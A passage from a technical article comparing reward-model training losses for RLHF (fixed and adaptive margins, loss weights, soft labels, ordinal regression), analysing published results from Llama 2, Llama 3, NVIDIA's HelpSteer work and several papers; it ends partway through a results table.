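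In principle, a developer who used the same margin throughout could undo the distortion by inverting the formula to get k = u(1 + au)/(u + a), because the best gap always rises with p. But the best gaps no longer add up as a single set of scores requires. In the earlier transitivity example, 73% of people preferred A to B, 73% preferred B to C, and 88% preferred A to C. With a margin of 1, the best gaps are 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88, but the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.30. No scores can fit all three, so training produces a compromise even with unlimited data.

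Rating-based margins can also reverse the order of two responses. Suppose that 60% of annotators call the first response "negligibly better", with a margin of 0, and 40% call the second "significantly better", with a margin of 3. The loss is then lowest when the second response scores 0.48 higher, whereas the plain loss would put the first ahead by 0.41. This result is defensible because the minority cares more, but it also gives extra influence to annotators who habitually choose the strongest rating.

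### Llama 2's comparison of margin sizes

Touvron and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, one with no margin, one with a small rating-based margin and one with a large one, and evaluated each on Meta's helpfulness test.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
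| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The small margin raised average accuracy by 0.5 points and the large one by 0.4. Both helped most on the clearest pairs, where the small margin gained 1.3 points and the large one 1.6. On the closest pairs, the small margin gained 0.5 points and the large one lost 0.2. Touvron and colleagues were willing to lose some accuracy on close pairs because they thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the chat model.

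Both versions gave the closest pairs a margin of zero, so the loss on those pairs was the same as in the plain model. Any change in accuracy on them must have come from the other pairs, which train the same network, or from chance. Early in training, when score gaps are near zero, the large margin gives a "significantly better" pair a weight of 0.95, against 0.5 for a "negligibly better" one. The ratio between these weights grows as the gaps widen. The clear pairs therefore have more influence on which features the network learns, and features that separate a good answer from a bad one may be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

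The half-point gain is small compared with the likely error. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches, so the helpfulness test had at most 14,000 pairs and the sampling error on each accuracy figure was at least 0.4 points. All three models were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between them are more reliable than that error suggests, but Meta reports only one result per setting. The steady rise in accuracy on "significantly better" pairs is better evidence of a real effect than the average gain.

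Touvron and colleagues also found that the margin pushed scores on the test set towards the extremes, splitting the distribution into two humps. The larger margin made the split more pronounced. They recommended more work on calibration, because reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

The shape of the distribution doesn't affect best-of-N sampling as long as the order of the responses stays the same. But PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts away from its starting point. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty, so a margin that widens all gaps lets the language model drift further. A developer can correct for this by rescaling the rewards, but the distribution would still have two humps, and a small difference in quality would still produce a large difference in reward whenever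 it moved a response from one hump to the other.

In another, more reassuring check, annotators rated individual responses on a seven-point scale, with three ratings each, and the reward models' average scores rose with the ratings. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the models were well calibrated overall, but this check doesn't test whether the gap between two responses' scores matches the share of people who prefer one of them.

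### The removal of the margin in Llama 3

Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same reward-model loss without the margin term, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". It gives no accuracy figures to support this, so it is unclear whether the benefit shrank to zero or became too small to justify the extra term.

The stated reason is plausible. Annotators agree more often on pairs they rate as clearly different, so ratings and votes carry much of the same information. With enough pairs of this kind, a model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss can learn from the labels alone to give them wide reward gaps, and the ratings add less.

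Changes in the data probably reduced the benefit further. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" pairs grew and the share of "significantly better" pairs fell, because the chat model improved and more often produced two good answers. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs with similar responses and trained the reward model only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Llama 2's schemes would have given these two ratings margins of 1 and 2/3, or 3 and 2, which is close to a fixed margin.

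Llama 3's annotators also edited some chosen responses to improve them, which produced three-way rankings (edited > chosen > rejected). They rated the strength of their preference before editing, so a margin between the edited and chosen responses would have had to come from another source.

The same filter also removes the pairs where Llama 2's large margin did harm. The decision to drop the margin is therefore good evidence about large datasets of clear preferences, but weaker evidence about small datasets of close preferences, which are more typical of creative writing.

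### Skywork-Reward's comparison of eight losses

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared the Bradley-Terry loss with seven alternatives. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 80,000 preference pairs and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | How it treats a pair | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Uses −log σ(g) | 93.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | Divides the gap by a constant | 93.7% |
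| Focal | Reduces the weight of pairs already ranked correctly | 93.6% |
| Focal with penalty | Keeps full weight on misranked pairs and reduces it on the rest | 93.4% |
| Hinge | Stops pushing at a fixed margin | 93.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with tempered log | Caps the loss on badly misranked pairs | 92.9% |
| Margin mean squared error | Pulls every gap towards a fixed margin from either side | 92.3% |
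| Cross-entropy | Classifies each response separately as good or bad | 87.6% |

The two fixed-margin losses, hinge and margin mean squared error, scored below plain Bradley-Terry. The comparison did not include Llama 2's loss, −log σ(g − m), so it is only indirect evidence about the margin in that loss.

Most of the differences are also too small to rank the losses. Dividing the gap by a constant shouldn't affect which response scores higher, because the network can multiply its scores by the same constant to compensate. Yet this version scored 1.5 points lower than plain Bradley-Terry on RewardBench's chat section and 0.7 points higher on safety. The chat section has only 358 pairs, so 1.5 points is about five of them. Differences of this size can evidently arise from the details of training, and the top five losses have average scores within half a point of one another.

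The models were also close to the benchmark's ceiling, and about 5,000 prompts in the original training data may have overlapped with RewardBench. When Liu and colleagues retrained the Bradley-Terry model without these prompts, its average rose slightly to 94.3%, so the overlap does not seem to have inflated the score. The comparison provides little information about subjective tasks. Most of the training pairs came from Magpie, a synthetic collection. Half of the 59,539 Magpie pairs the team selected were mathematics, while 1.3% were creative writing and 0.6% were role-play.

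### Direct tests on smaller models

Two later papers report results for a margin inside the sigmoid. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, took the margins from the preference strengths recorded in the training data and tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, reprinted results from an earlier paper as baselines for their method. Both papers used subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, and tested on RewardBench. The table gives the change in percentage points from adding the margin.

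| Source, model and training pairs | Average without a margin | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 80,000 | 72.3% | +0.6 | −2.9 | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3B, 80,000 | 75.2% | +2.2 | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +7.2 | +2.0 |
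| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | +2.5 | 0.0 | −9.4 | +14.3 | +1.9 |

Xie and colleagues' results resemble Llama 2's with the large margin. Accuracy rose on ordinary chat pairs, which are easy, and fell on Chat-Hard and on reasoning, where the two responses often differ by a single mistake. The Llama model's average accuracy may have fallen less than the table shows. The paper lists its average without a margin as 75.2%, but the four category scores average 74.7%, which would reduce the drop from 1.1 points to about 0.6.

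Xie and colleagues suggest that the reward models overfitted to noisy strength labels, but their main finding points to another possible cause. The size of a training update depends on the distance between the two responses' hidden states as well as on the ranking error, so pairs with similar hidden states get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. If annotators also give stronger ratings to pairs whose hidden states are far apart, a rating-based margin adds weight to pairs that already have too much. When the team corrected for this distance, accuracy with the Gemma model rose to 73.6% without a margin and 72.3% with one, so the margin still lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

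The gains in the other two rows come almost entirely from reasoning. With 40,000 pairs, the margin cut safety accuracy by more than nine points, which suggests that these results are unstable. A poorly tuned baseline probably explains much of the apparent benefit. The plain Gemma model scored 65.3% on reasoning after training on 400,000 pairs, whereas the one that Xie and colleagues tuned reached 75.4% with 80,000. This 10.1-point difference is larger than the 7.2-point gain from the margin, although other training details may have contributed to it. The tuned comparison, which favours the plain loss, deserves more weight.

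*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, Microsoft, 2023) compared two ways of setting the margin in 7-billion-parameter models trained with the hinge loss. For pairs of machine-written answers, one model had a fixed margin of 0.25 and the other had margins based on scores from GPT-4. The two models ranked human answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange equally well. The study did not test a model without a margin.

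A language model wrote additional answers by merging the two most popular human ones. The fixed-margin model scored the merged answer above the most popular human answer 99% of the time, compared with 59% for the other model. The training labels treated the merged answer as better, so the fixed-margin model was more accurate by that measure. But Rosset and colleagues interpreted the scores as a sign of overfitting to the style and length of machine-written text, and thought finer-grained margins could help prevent it. GPT-4's scores were also used to filter out pairs of similar quality, so the margin may not be the only cause of the difference.

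### Fixed margins in recent recipes

Recent recipes mostly use the Bradley-Terry loss without a margin. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes pairwise Bradley-Terry training as the standard method. NVIDIA used the loss without a margin to train the 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Lambert writes that using the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

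Fixed margins still appear in teaching material and in some losses for direct preference optimisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a minimum gap between the two responses' scores as one of several remedies for the limitations of the Bradley-Terry loss. But a minimum gap would make the loss handle ties worse, because it would push the scores of nearly equal responses further apart.

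*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "margin" to mean a weight on the loss. Its "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10 and subtracts nothing inside the sigmoid.

A fixed margin inside the sigmoid has a sound statistical use when annotators can declare a tie. If two responses have equal scores and the margin is 1, σ(g − m) gives each a 27% chance of winning. In P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the remaining 46% is the probability of a tie.

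*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies a loss with ties to a reward model for generated video. It reports that plain Bradley-Terry often produced sizeable score gaps on tied pairs, while the loss with ties kept those gaps near zero and the gaps on decisive pairs wide. The threshold is fixed at 5. If it enters the formula as in Rao and Kupper's model, it is equivalent to a margin of log 5, or about 1.6, on every decisive pair. The tied pairs counteract that margin by pulling the scores of similar responses together, whereas Llama 2's margin loss had no tied pairs.

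## Margins compared with loss weights, soft labels and ordinal models

A margin is one way to use the strength of a preference. Developers can also multiply a pair's loss by a weight, replace its label with a probability, or train the model to predict the annotator's rating. In the formulas below, g is the reward gap.

| Method | Loss for one pair | What the developer chooses for each rating |
|---|---|---|
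| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | A margin m |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry loss | −w log σ(g) | A weight w |
| Soft label | −q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g) | A probability q |
| Ordinal regression | −log P(rating, given g) | Nothing, because training learns the thresholds between ratings |

### How a margin differs from a weight

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled Bradley-Terry loss with HelpSteer2-Preference. It multiplies each pair's loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data.

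A margin also acts as a weight, but its size depends on the reward gap. Dividing the gradient with a margin by the gradient without one gives

σ(m − g) / σ(−g) = (1 + exp(g)) / (1 + exp(g − m))

This ratio runs from 1 for badly misranked pairs to exp(m) for pairs ranked correctly by a wide gap, whereas a weight of 3 triples the gradient for every pair. A margin of 3 gives a larger gradient than a weight of 3 when the gap is above about 0.85, and a smaller one below that.

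Wang and colleagues calculated the losses for eight combinations of reward gap and preference strength, using the strength as both the margin and the weight. The last two columns show the size of the gradient.

| Reward gap | Strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Margin gradient | Scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
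| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The two methods treat mistakes more differently than their loss values suggest. At a gap of −1 and a strength of 3, the margin and scaled losses are almost equal, but the scaled loss has a gradient more than twice as large. Wang and colleagues worried that the margin's high loss on a correctly ranked pair (2.13 at a gap of 1) could lead the model away from a correct prediction. However, the gradient on that pair still widens the gap. Any harm would come through other pairs, which have less influence on the shared network because of that gradient.

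The two methods also differ in how much the rating matters when the model misranks a pair. If the model misranks a pair by 3 points, a margin gives a "much better" label only 1.02 times the gradient of a "slightly better" one, whereas a weight gives it three times as much. This matters for labelling errors, which Wang and colleagues expect to be more common among slight preferences. If the reward model is otherwise accurate, a mislabelled pair will usually look misranked, so a margin gives a doubtful "slightly better" label almost as large a gradient as a clear "much better" one.

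Giving every pair the same weight changes only the effective learning rate, so the best gap for a divided pair stays at log(p / (1 − p)). Weights that depend on the rating can still make the best gap favour the minority's choice. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other, weights of 1 and 3 give the two sides totals of 0.6 and 1.2, and the best gap favours the minority's choice by log(1.2 / 0.6) ≈ 0.69. Like rating-based margins, these weights give more influence to annotators who habitually choose extreme ratings.

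### NVIDIA's comparison of the three losses

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same 6,766 pairs with each loss, choosing the best of three learning rates for each. They did this twice, starting once from the ordinary chat model and once from a regression model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
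|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Plain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% | 91.5% |
| Chat model | Margin | 98.0% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Chat model | Scaled | 97.8% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Regression model | Plain | 98.9% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 92.7% |
| Regression model | Margin | 98.3% | 83.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| Regression model | Scaled | 98.0% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 93.7% |

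The scaled loss scored highest from both starting models. It was the only one of the three losses to improve on the regression model, which scored 93.0% before any training on pairs. The margin lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard and reasoning when training started from the chat model, as it did in Xie and colleagues' experiments on smaller models, but raised both slightly when training started from the regression model. The harm may therefore depend on how good the scores are when training begins.

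The differences are small, and the way the team chose checkpoints makes them less certain. For each run, they tested up to four checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the best score. With three learning rates, they could test each loss up to twelve times on the same benchmark they used to compare the losses. This doesn't favour any one loss, but it makes every score depend more on chance. The choice of training pairs mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the team put back the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most, the best scaled model's score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%.

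NVIDIA kept the scaled loss in 2025, when Wang and colleagues used it for all their Bradley-Terry models in HelpSteer3-Preference. They cited the earlier result and did not repeat the comparison.

INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, used the same loss with steeper weights. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *INF Outcome Reward Model*, the developers had GPT-4o grade how much better the chosen response was in about 80,000 pairs. They first used weights of 1, 2 and 3, then got better results with 1, 3 and 10, though the card gives no figures for the improvement. The developers also enlarged the scoring layer and averaged two trained models, so the final score of 95.1% is little evidence of the weights' effect.

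INF-ORM's values of 1, 3 and 10 are loss weights, although later work called them "margins". If the reward model scores the preferred response 3 points higher, a weight of 10 gives a loss of 0.49, while a margin of 10 would give 7.00. When the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap, a weight of w has about the same effect as a margin of log w. On such pairs, INF-ORM's weights act like margins of 0, 1.1 and 2.3, which are close to the even steps of Llama 2's larger margins. NVIDIA's weights of 1, 2 and 3 act like margins of only 0, 0.7 and 1.1.

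### Soft labels

A soft label turns the rating into a probability q that people prefer the chosen response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of strength. The loss has the same form as the average loss for a divided pair, so it is lowest when the reward gap is log(q / (1 − q)). For these four probabilities, the gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

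With soft labels, each rating sets a finite target for the reward gap. If the gap grows past that target, the gradient changes sign and narrows the gap. With a margin or a loss weight, widening the gap on a pair with a single label always lowers the loss. A soft label of 0.5 also lets developers train on ties instead of having to discard them.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) justify this loss by assuming that, for each pair, the average of the annotators' soft labels equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose this share is 80% and annotators can answer "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0). The assumption holds if 60% answer "better" and 40% answer "same", because the average is 0.8.

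Finer labels help because they are less noisy. If 75% of people prefer a response, yes-or-no labels vary between 1 and 0, while annotators who all answer "slightly better" always give 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is the same in both cases but finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate in-domain and out-of-domain, and including some ties also helped. One set of labels used the exact preference probability, which nobody can observe for real annotators, so the experiments test the benefit of finer labels more than the assumption.

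The assumption is doubtful when people rate how strongly they feel. Suppose 90% of readers find one story slightly better and 10% find the other slightly better. If these ratings are given labels of 0.75 and 0.25, the average label is 0.70. The loss is then lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, although the gap should be 2.20 to match the 90% preference. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would make the labels consistent, but annotators would have to predict other people's tastes, which is hard for fiction or role-play.

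### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues, whose framework appeared in March 2026, model the rating directly. They apply the ordered logit model, a standard statistical method for ratings on an ordered scale. It adds random noise to the reward gap, and thresholds divide the possible results into ratings. If a rating lies between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, its probability is

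P(rating) = σ(b − g) − σ(a − g)

HelpSteer's averaged ratings run from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie, so the model needs six thresholds. Suppose that they are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and that the first response scores 1 point higher. The model then predicts these ratings:

| Rating | Probability |
|---|---|
| First response much better | 12% |
| First response better | 26% |
| First response slightly better | 24% |
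| Tie | 20% |
| Second response better, by any amount | 18% |

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded rating, and training adjusts the thresholds a and b along with the reward model. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap g is 1 − σ(a − g) − σ(b − g), which is zero halfway between the thresholds. A "slightly better" label therefore moves the gap towards a moderate value from either side, much as a soft label does.

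In the ordinal model, the highest rating has no upper threshold, so its loss reduces to −log σ(g − a), where g is the reward gap. This is Llama 2's margin loss with the learned threshold a as the margin. The two methods differ on weaker ratings, where the ordinal loss penalizes gaps that are too large and the margin loss does not.

Afsharrad and colleagues test two versions of this loss. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds in both directions, so it has three numbers to learn, while the asymmetric version has six. They also test an "all-threshold" loss, which sums a margin-style penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of.

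### Do hand-set margins match any model of how people rate?

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels are ad hoc. They argue that developers choose the numbers by intuition and that these losses don't follow from any account of how people assign ratings.

With rating-based margins, σ(g − m) isn't a valid probability of the recorded rating, because its values for all possible ratings don't consistently add up to 1. With NVIDIA's margins of 1, 2 and 3 in each direction, they add up to 0.87 at a reward gap of zero and 2.14 at a gap of 3. Because the total rises with the gap, training can lower the loss by widening gaps beyond what the ratings justify. This helps explain why margins exaggerate small majorities.

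A margin loss represents the probability that a noisy difference in quality exceeds a threshold (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*). But a rating of "better" means that the difference lies between one threshold and the next, and the margin loss omits the upper limit. A single fixed margin can be part of a complete model if annotators may declare ties, as in Rao and Kupper's version of the Bradley-Terry model, which is ordinal regression with three ratings.

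The objection is weaker for loss weights and soft labels. A weight can simply reflect how much the developer cares about getting a pair right, so it needn't describe how people rate. Soft labels are based on a model, Liu and colleagues' assumption about averages, but developers still have to choose the probabilities.

Ordinal regression also makes questionable assumptions. It uses one set of thresholds for all annotators, but HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that groups of annotators use the scale differently. Ratings of general, science and programming pairs cluster around "better" in each direction, while ratings of multilingual pairs cluster around a tie. Different companies managed the annotators for the two sets of pairs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements. Another possible explanation is that the multilingual prompts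 were easier. Either way, a margin or threshold fitted to one group may be wrong for the other.

Like the Bradley-Terry model, the ordered logit model can't distinguish a divided pair from a tie. If half of readers find one ending much better and half find it much worse, it predicts the same mixture of ratings as when no reader prefers either ending. Training on averaged ratings loses the division before the model is fitted, because −3 and 3 average to zero.

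Learning the thresholds does not remove hand-tuning either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model sorts every training pair into the right rating, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further. They penalise large thresholds to stop these values growing without limit, and they chose the strength of the penalty separately for different models and datasets.

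### Results for ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The averages below are over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
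| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Symmetric ordinal regression did best on average and came first in seven of the twelve comparisons. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on RewardBench, consistent with NVIDIA's experiment, but in only two of six on RM-Bench, which controls for length and formatting. The advantage of weights over margins may therefore not extend beyond RewardBench.

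The researchers trained each combination of model, dataset and loss only once, but the asymmetric version's result suggests how much scores vary between runs. It averaged 3.4 points lower on RewardBench than the symmetric version, though it has only three more parameters in a network with billions. Overfitting from three extra parameters is unlikely to cause such a large drop. If unstable training caused it, the symmetric version's 3.1-point lead over the margin loss could be partly luck too. The main comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods works better than ignoring the ratings.

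Afsharrad and colleagues compared symmetric ordinal regression with the plain loss in one case, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench and the plain model made 433. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response 0.50 higher on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. They interpret this as better calibration, but the penalty on thresholds also keeps all the ordinal model's scores in a narrow range. Dividing the plain model's scores by eight would shrink the gaps on its misranked pairs about as much without correcting any of them. A fair comparison would measure these gaps relative to each model's typical gap on correctly ranked pairs.

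The team also tested how well the models predicted the ratings themselves, using 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. It fitted thresholds for the margin, scaled and soft-label models after training.

| Method | Exact rating | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 10.9% | 37.1% |

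In the full dataset, about 22% of pairs are ties and another 33% are slight preferences. If the test pairs are similar, always answering "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, which beats all three baselines. A likely reason the baselines did poorly is that the team fitted their thresholds to the training pairs, where five epochs of training had probably widened the gaps. Fitting the thresholds to held-out pairs would be a fairer test. Ordinal regression clearly beats the constant answer, so it learns something about preference strength.

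That knowledge may contribute little to ranking. Even when the researchers randomly moved every training label up or down one level, RewardBench accuracy stayed between about 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. They attribute this to the learned thresholds absorbing systematic bias, but random shifts in both directions introduce little such bias. The simpler explanation is that the direction of the preference matters most, and a rough idea of its strength is enough. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

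### A distribution of scores for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, uses an ordered scale for the responses and not for the annotators' ratings of pairs. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. It needs no new scoring layer, because it reads these probabilities from the language model's own predictions for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token. The probability that the chosen response wins is

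P(chosen wins) = Σₛ P(chosen scores s) × P(rejected scores below s)

and the loss is the negative log of this sum. Equal scores don't count as a win, so the chosen response has to score at least one point higher. This works like a small fixed margin: if both responses had an equal chance of every score, each would win only 44% of the time.

The model could in principle represent a divisive story by putting half the probability on 2 and half on 9, but the loss doesn't specifically encourage this. Moving probability to a higher score for the chosen response never reduces its chance of winning, and the final reward is the average score, which doesn't show whether the probability was split.

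The basic method uses only the direction of each preference. An extended version, region flooding tuning, also uses quality labels for individual responses and steers their scores towards 7–9 for "good", 4–6 for "normal" and 1–3 for "bad". The researchers tested both versions on role-play, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 31,000 labelled training examples and a test set of 500 questions with five to ten responses each. For their scaled Bradley-Terry baseline, they used INF-ORM's weights and assigned them according to the same quality labels.

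| Method | Uses quality labels | Pair accuracy, role-play data only | Pair accuracy, general data added | Top-scored response is "good", general data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | No | 70.4% | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Ordinal probabilistic model | No | 71.3% | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Yes | 71.0% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinal probabilistic model with region flooding | Yes | 72.1% | 75.8% | 55.8% |

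When methods use the same labels, the ordinal model improves pair accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Its advantage grows to 2.4 to 2.9 points when the test is whether the top-scored response is good, which is closer to how developers use a reward model in best-of-N sampling. Weighting the ordinary loss improves pair accuracy by 0.6 points with role-play data alone and by 1.5 points with general data added. These are single results, and the experiment doesn't include a margin inside the sigmoid.

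The quality of the labels also affected the results. On general benchmarks, where the labels came from an AI system with simple manual corrections, region flooding lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's average from 74.2% to 73.9%. It helped on role-play, where the researchers used more careful manual labels. Adding an equal amount of general preference data raised pair accuracy on role-play by 3.1 to 4.3 points for all four methods, more than any change of loss did.

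## Adaptive margins computed for each pair, and the case that they improve generalisation

Rating-based margins require annotators to rate how strongly they prefer a response, but many preference datasets record only which response was preferred. Adaptive margins come from a model or a statistic instead, so developers can use them on any set of pairs. The loss is still −log σ(g − m), where g is the reward gap, but the margin m varies from pair to pair.

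Researchers disagree about which pairs should have the larger margins.

| Method | Source of the margin | Pairs meant to get the larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Average reward gap across several trained reward models | Pairs those models find clear |
| Reward confidence | Average reward gap in the current training batch | Pairs with a below-average gap |
| Optimal transport | Similarity of the responses and difference in their scores | Pairs the model finds hard to separate |

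The act-adaptive margin, which depends on the reward model's own language-modelling loss on the two responses, is a more recent alternative.

### Averaging the gaps of several reward models

One of the earlier methods, from 2024, uses an ensemble of separately trained reward models. As Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, describe it, the margin for a pair is the average reward gap across the ensemble. With K reward models, that is

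m = (1/K) Σₖ [rₖ(x, chosen) − rₖ(x, rejected)]

Suppose three reward models give a pair gaps of 2.5, 2.0 and 0.9. Its margin is their mean, 1.8. Another pair with gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 gets a margin of 0.1. The developer then trains a new reward model, treating these margins as fixed numbers.

The margin has to be inside the sigmoid. A misplaced bracket can turn the loss into −[log σ(g) − m], which equals −log σ(g) + m. Since m doesn't depend on the new model's weights, its derivative is zero and training is identical to plain Bradley-Terry. The only visible difference would be a loss curve shifted by the average margin.

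Averaging several models removes some of the randomness of individual training runs, but it keeps any bias they share. If they all score longer responses higher, the margins will be largest where the chosen response is longer, and the new model will learn that bias more strongly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on annotator disagreement, ordinary reward models produced score gaps as wide on pairs where annotators were divided as on pairs where everyone agreed. An ensemble of such models would therefore set large margins on many pairs that ought to have small ones.

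### Reward confidence: the average gap in a batch

Another method needs fewer resources because it uses only the reward model being trained. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, first had GPT-4 rate preference strength in part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, on Llama 2's four-level scale. Margins based on these ratings raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had labelled and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the full test set.

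They also noticed that more accurate reward models had wider average gaps, and designed a loss to widen the gaps without any ratings. For each batch of B pairs, it works as follows:

1. Compute the reward gap g of every pair and the batch average, m = (1/B) Σ g.
2. For pairs with g below m, use −log σ(g − m).
3. For all other pairs, use the plain loss, −log σ(g).

The reasoning behind this design is weak. A model that has learned more will naturally have wider gaps, but widening the gaps doesn't by itself teach a model anything. The design's effect on which pairs dominate the gradient is more promising. For example, in a batch with gaps of 4, 2, 1 and −1, the margin is 1.5.

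| Reward gap | Gradient weight, plain loss | Gradient weight, batch-average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.622 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.924 |

The margin more than doubles the weight of the pair that the model ranks correctly by a small gap, and does not change the weights of the clear pairs. It also makes the weight drop abruptly at the average gap, from 0.50 for a pair with a gap of 1.49 to 0.18 for a pair with a gap of 1.51.

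The training code also has to treat the batch average as a constant. Otherwise the model can lower the loss on below-average pairs by narrowing the gaps on other pairs, which reduces the average. This narrowing would exactly cancel the widening of the below-average pairs' own gaps, so those pairs would have no net effect on the average gap.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on six preference datasets: the Anthropic data, OpenAssistant conversations, WebGPT answers, Stanford's collection of Reddit preferences, Chatbot Arena and Reddit summaries. They fine-tuned five base models for one epoch with batches of 128 pairs and the same learning rate throughout. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

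| Base model | Plain Bradley-Terry | Average gain | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.1% | +2.1 | 0.4 to 6.3 |
| TinyLlama chat, 1.1 billion | 68.5% | +0.5 | 0.0 to 1.1 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 66.5% | +0.9 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
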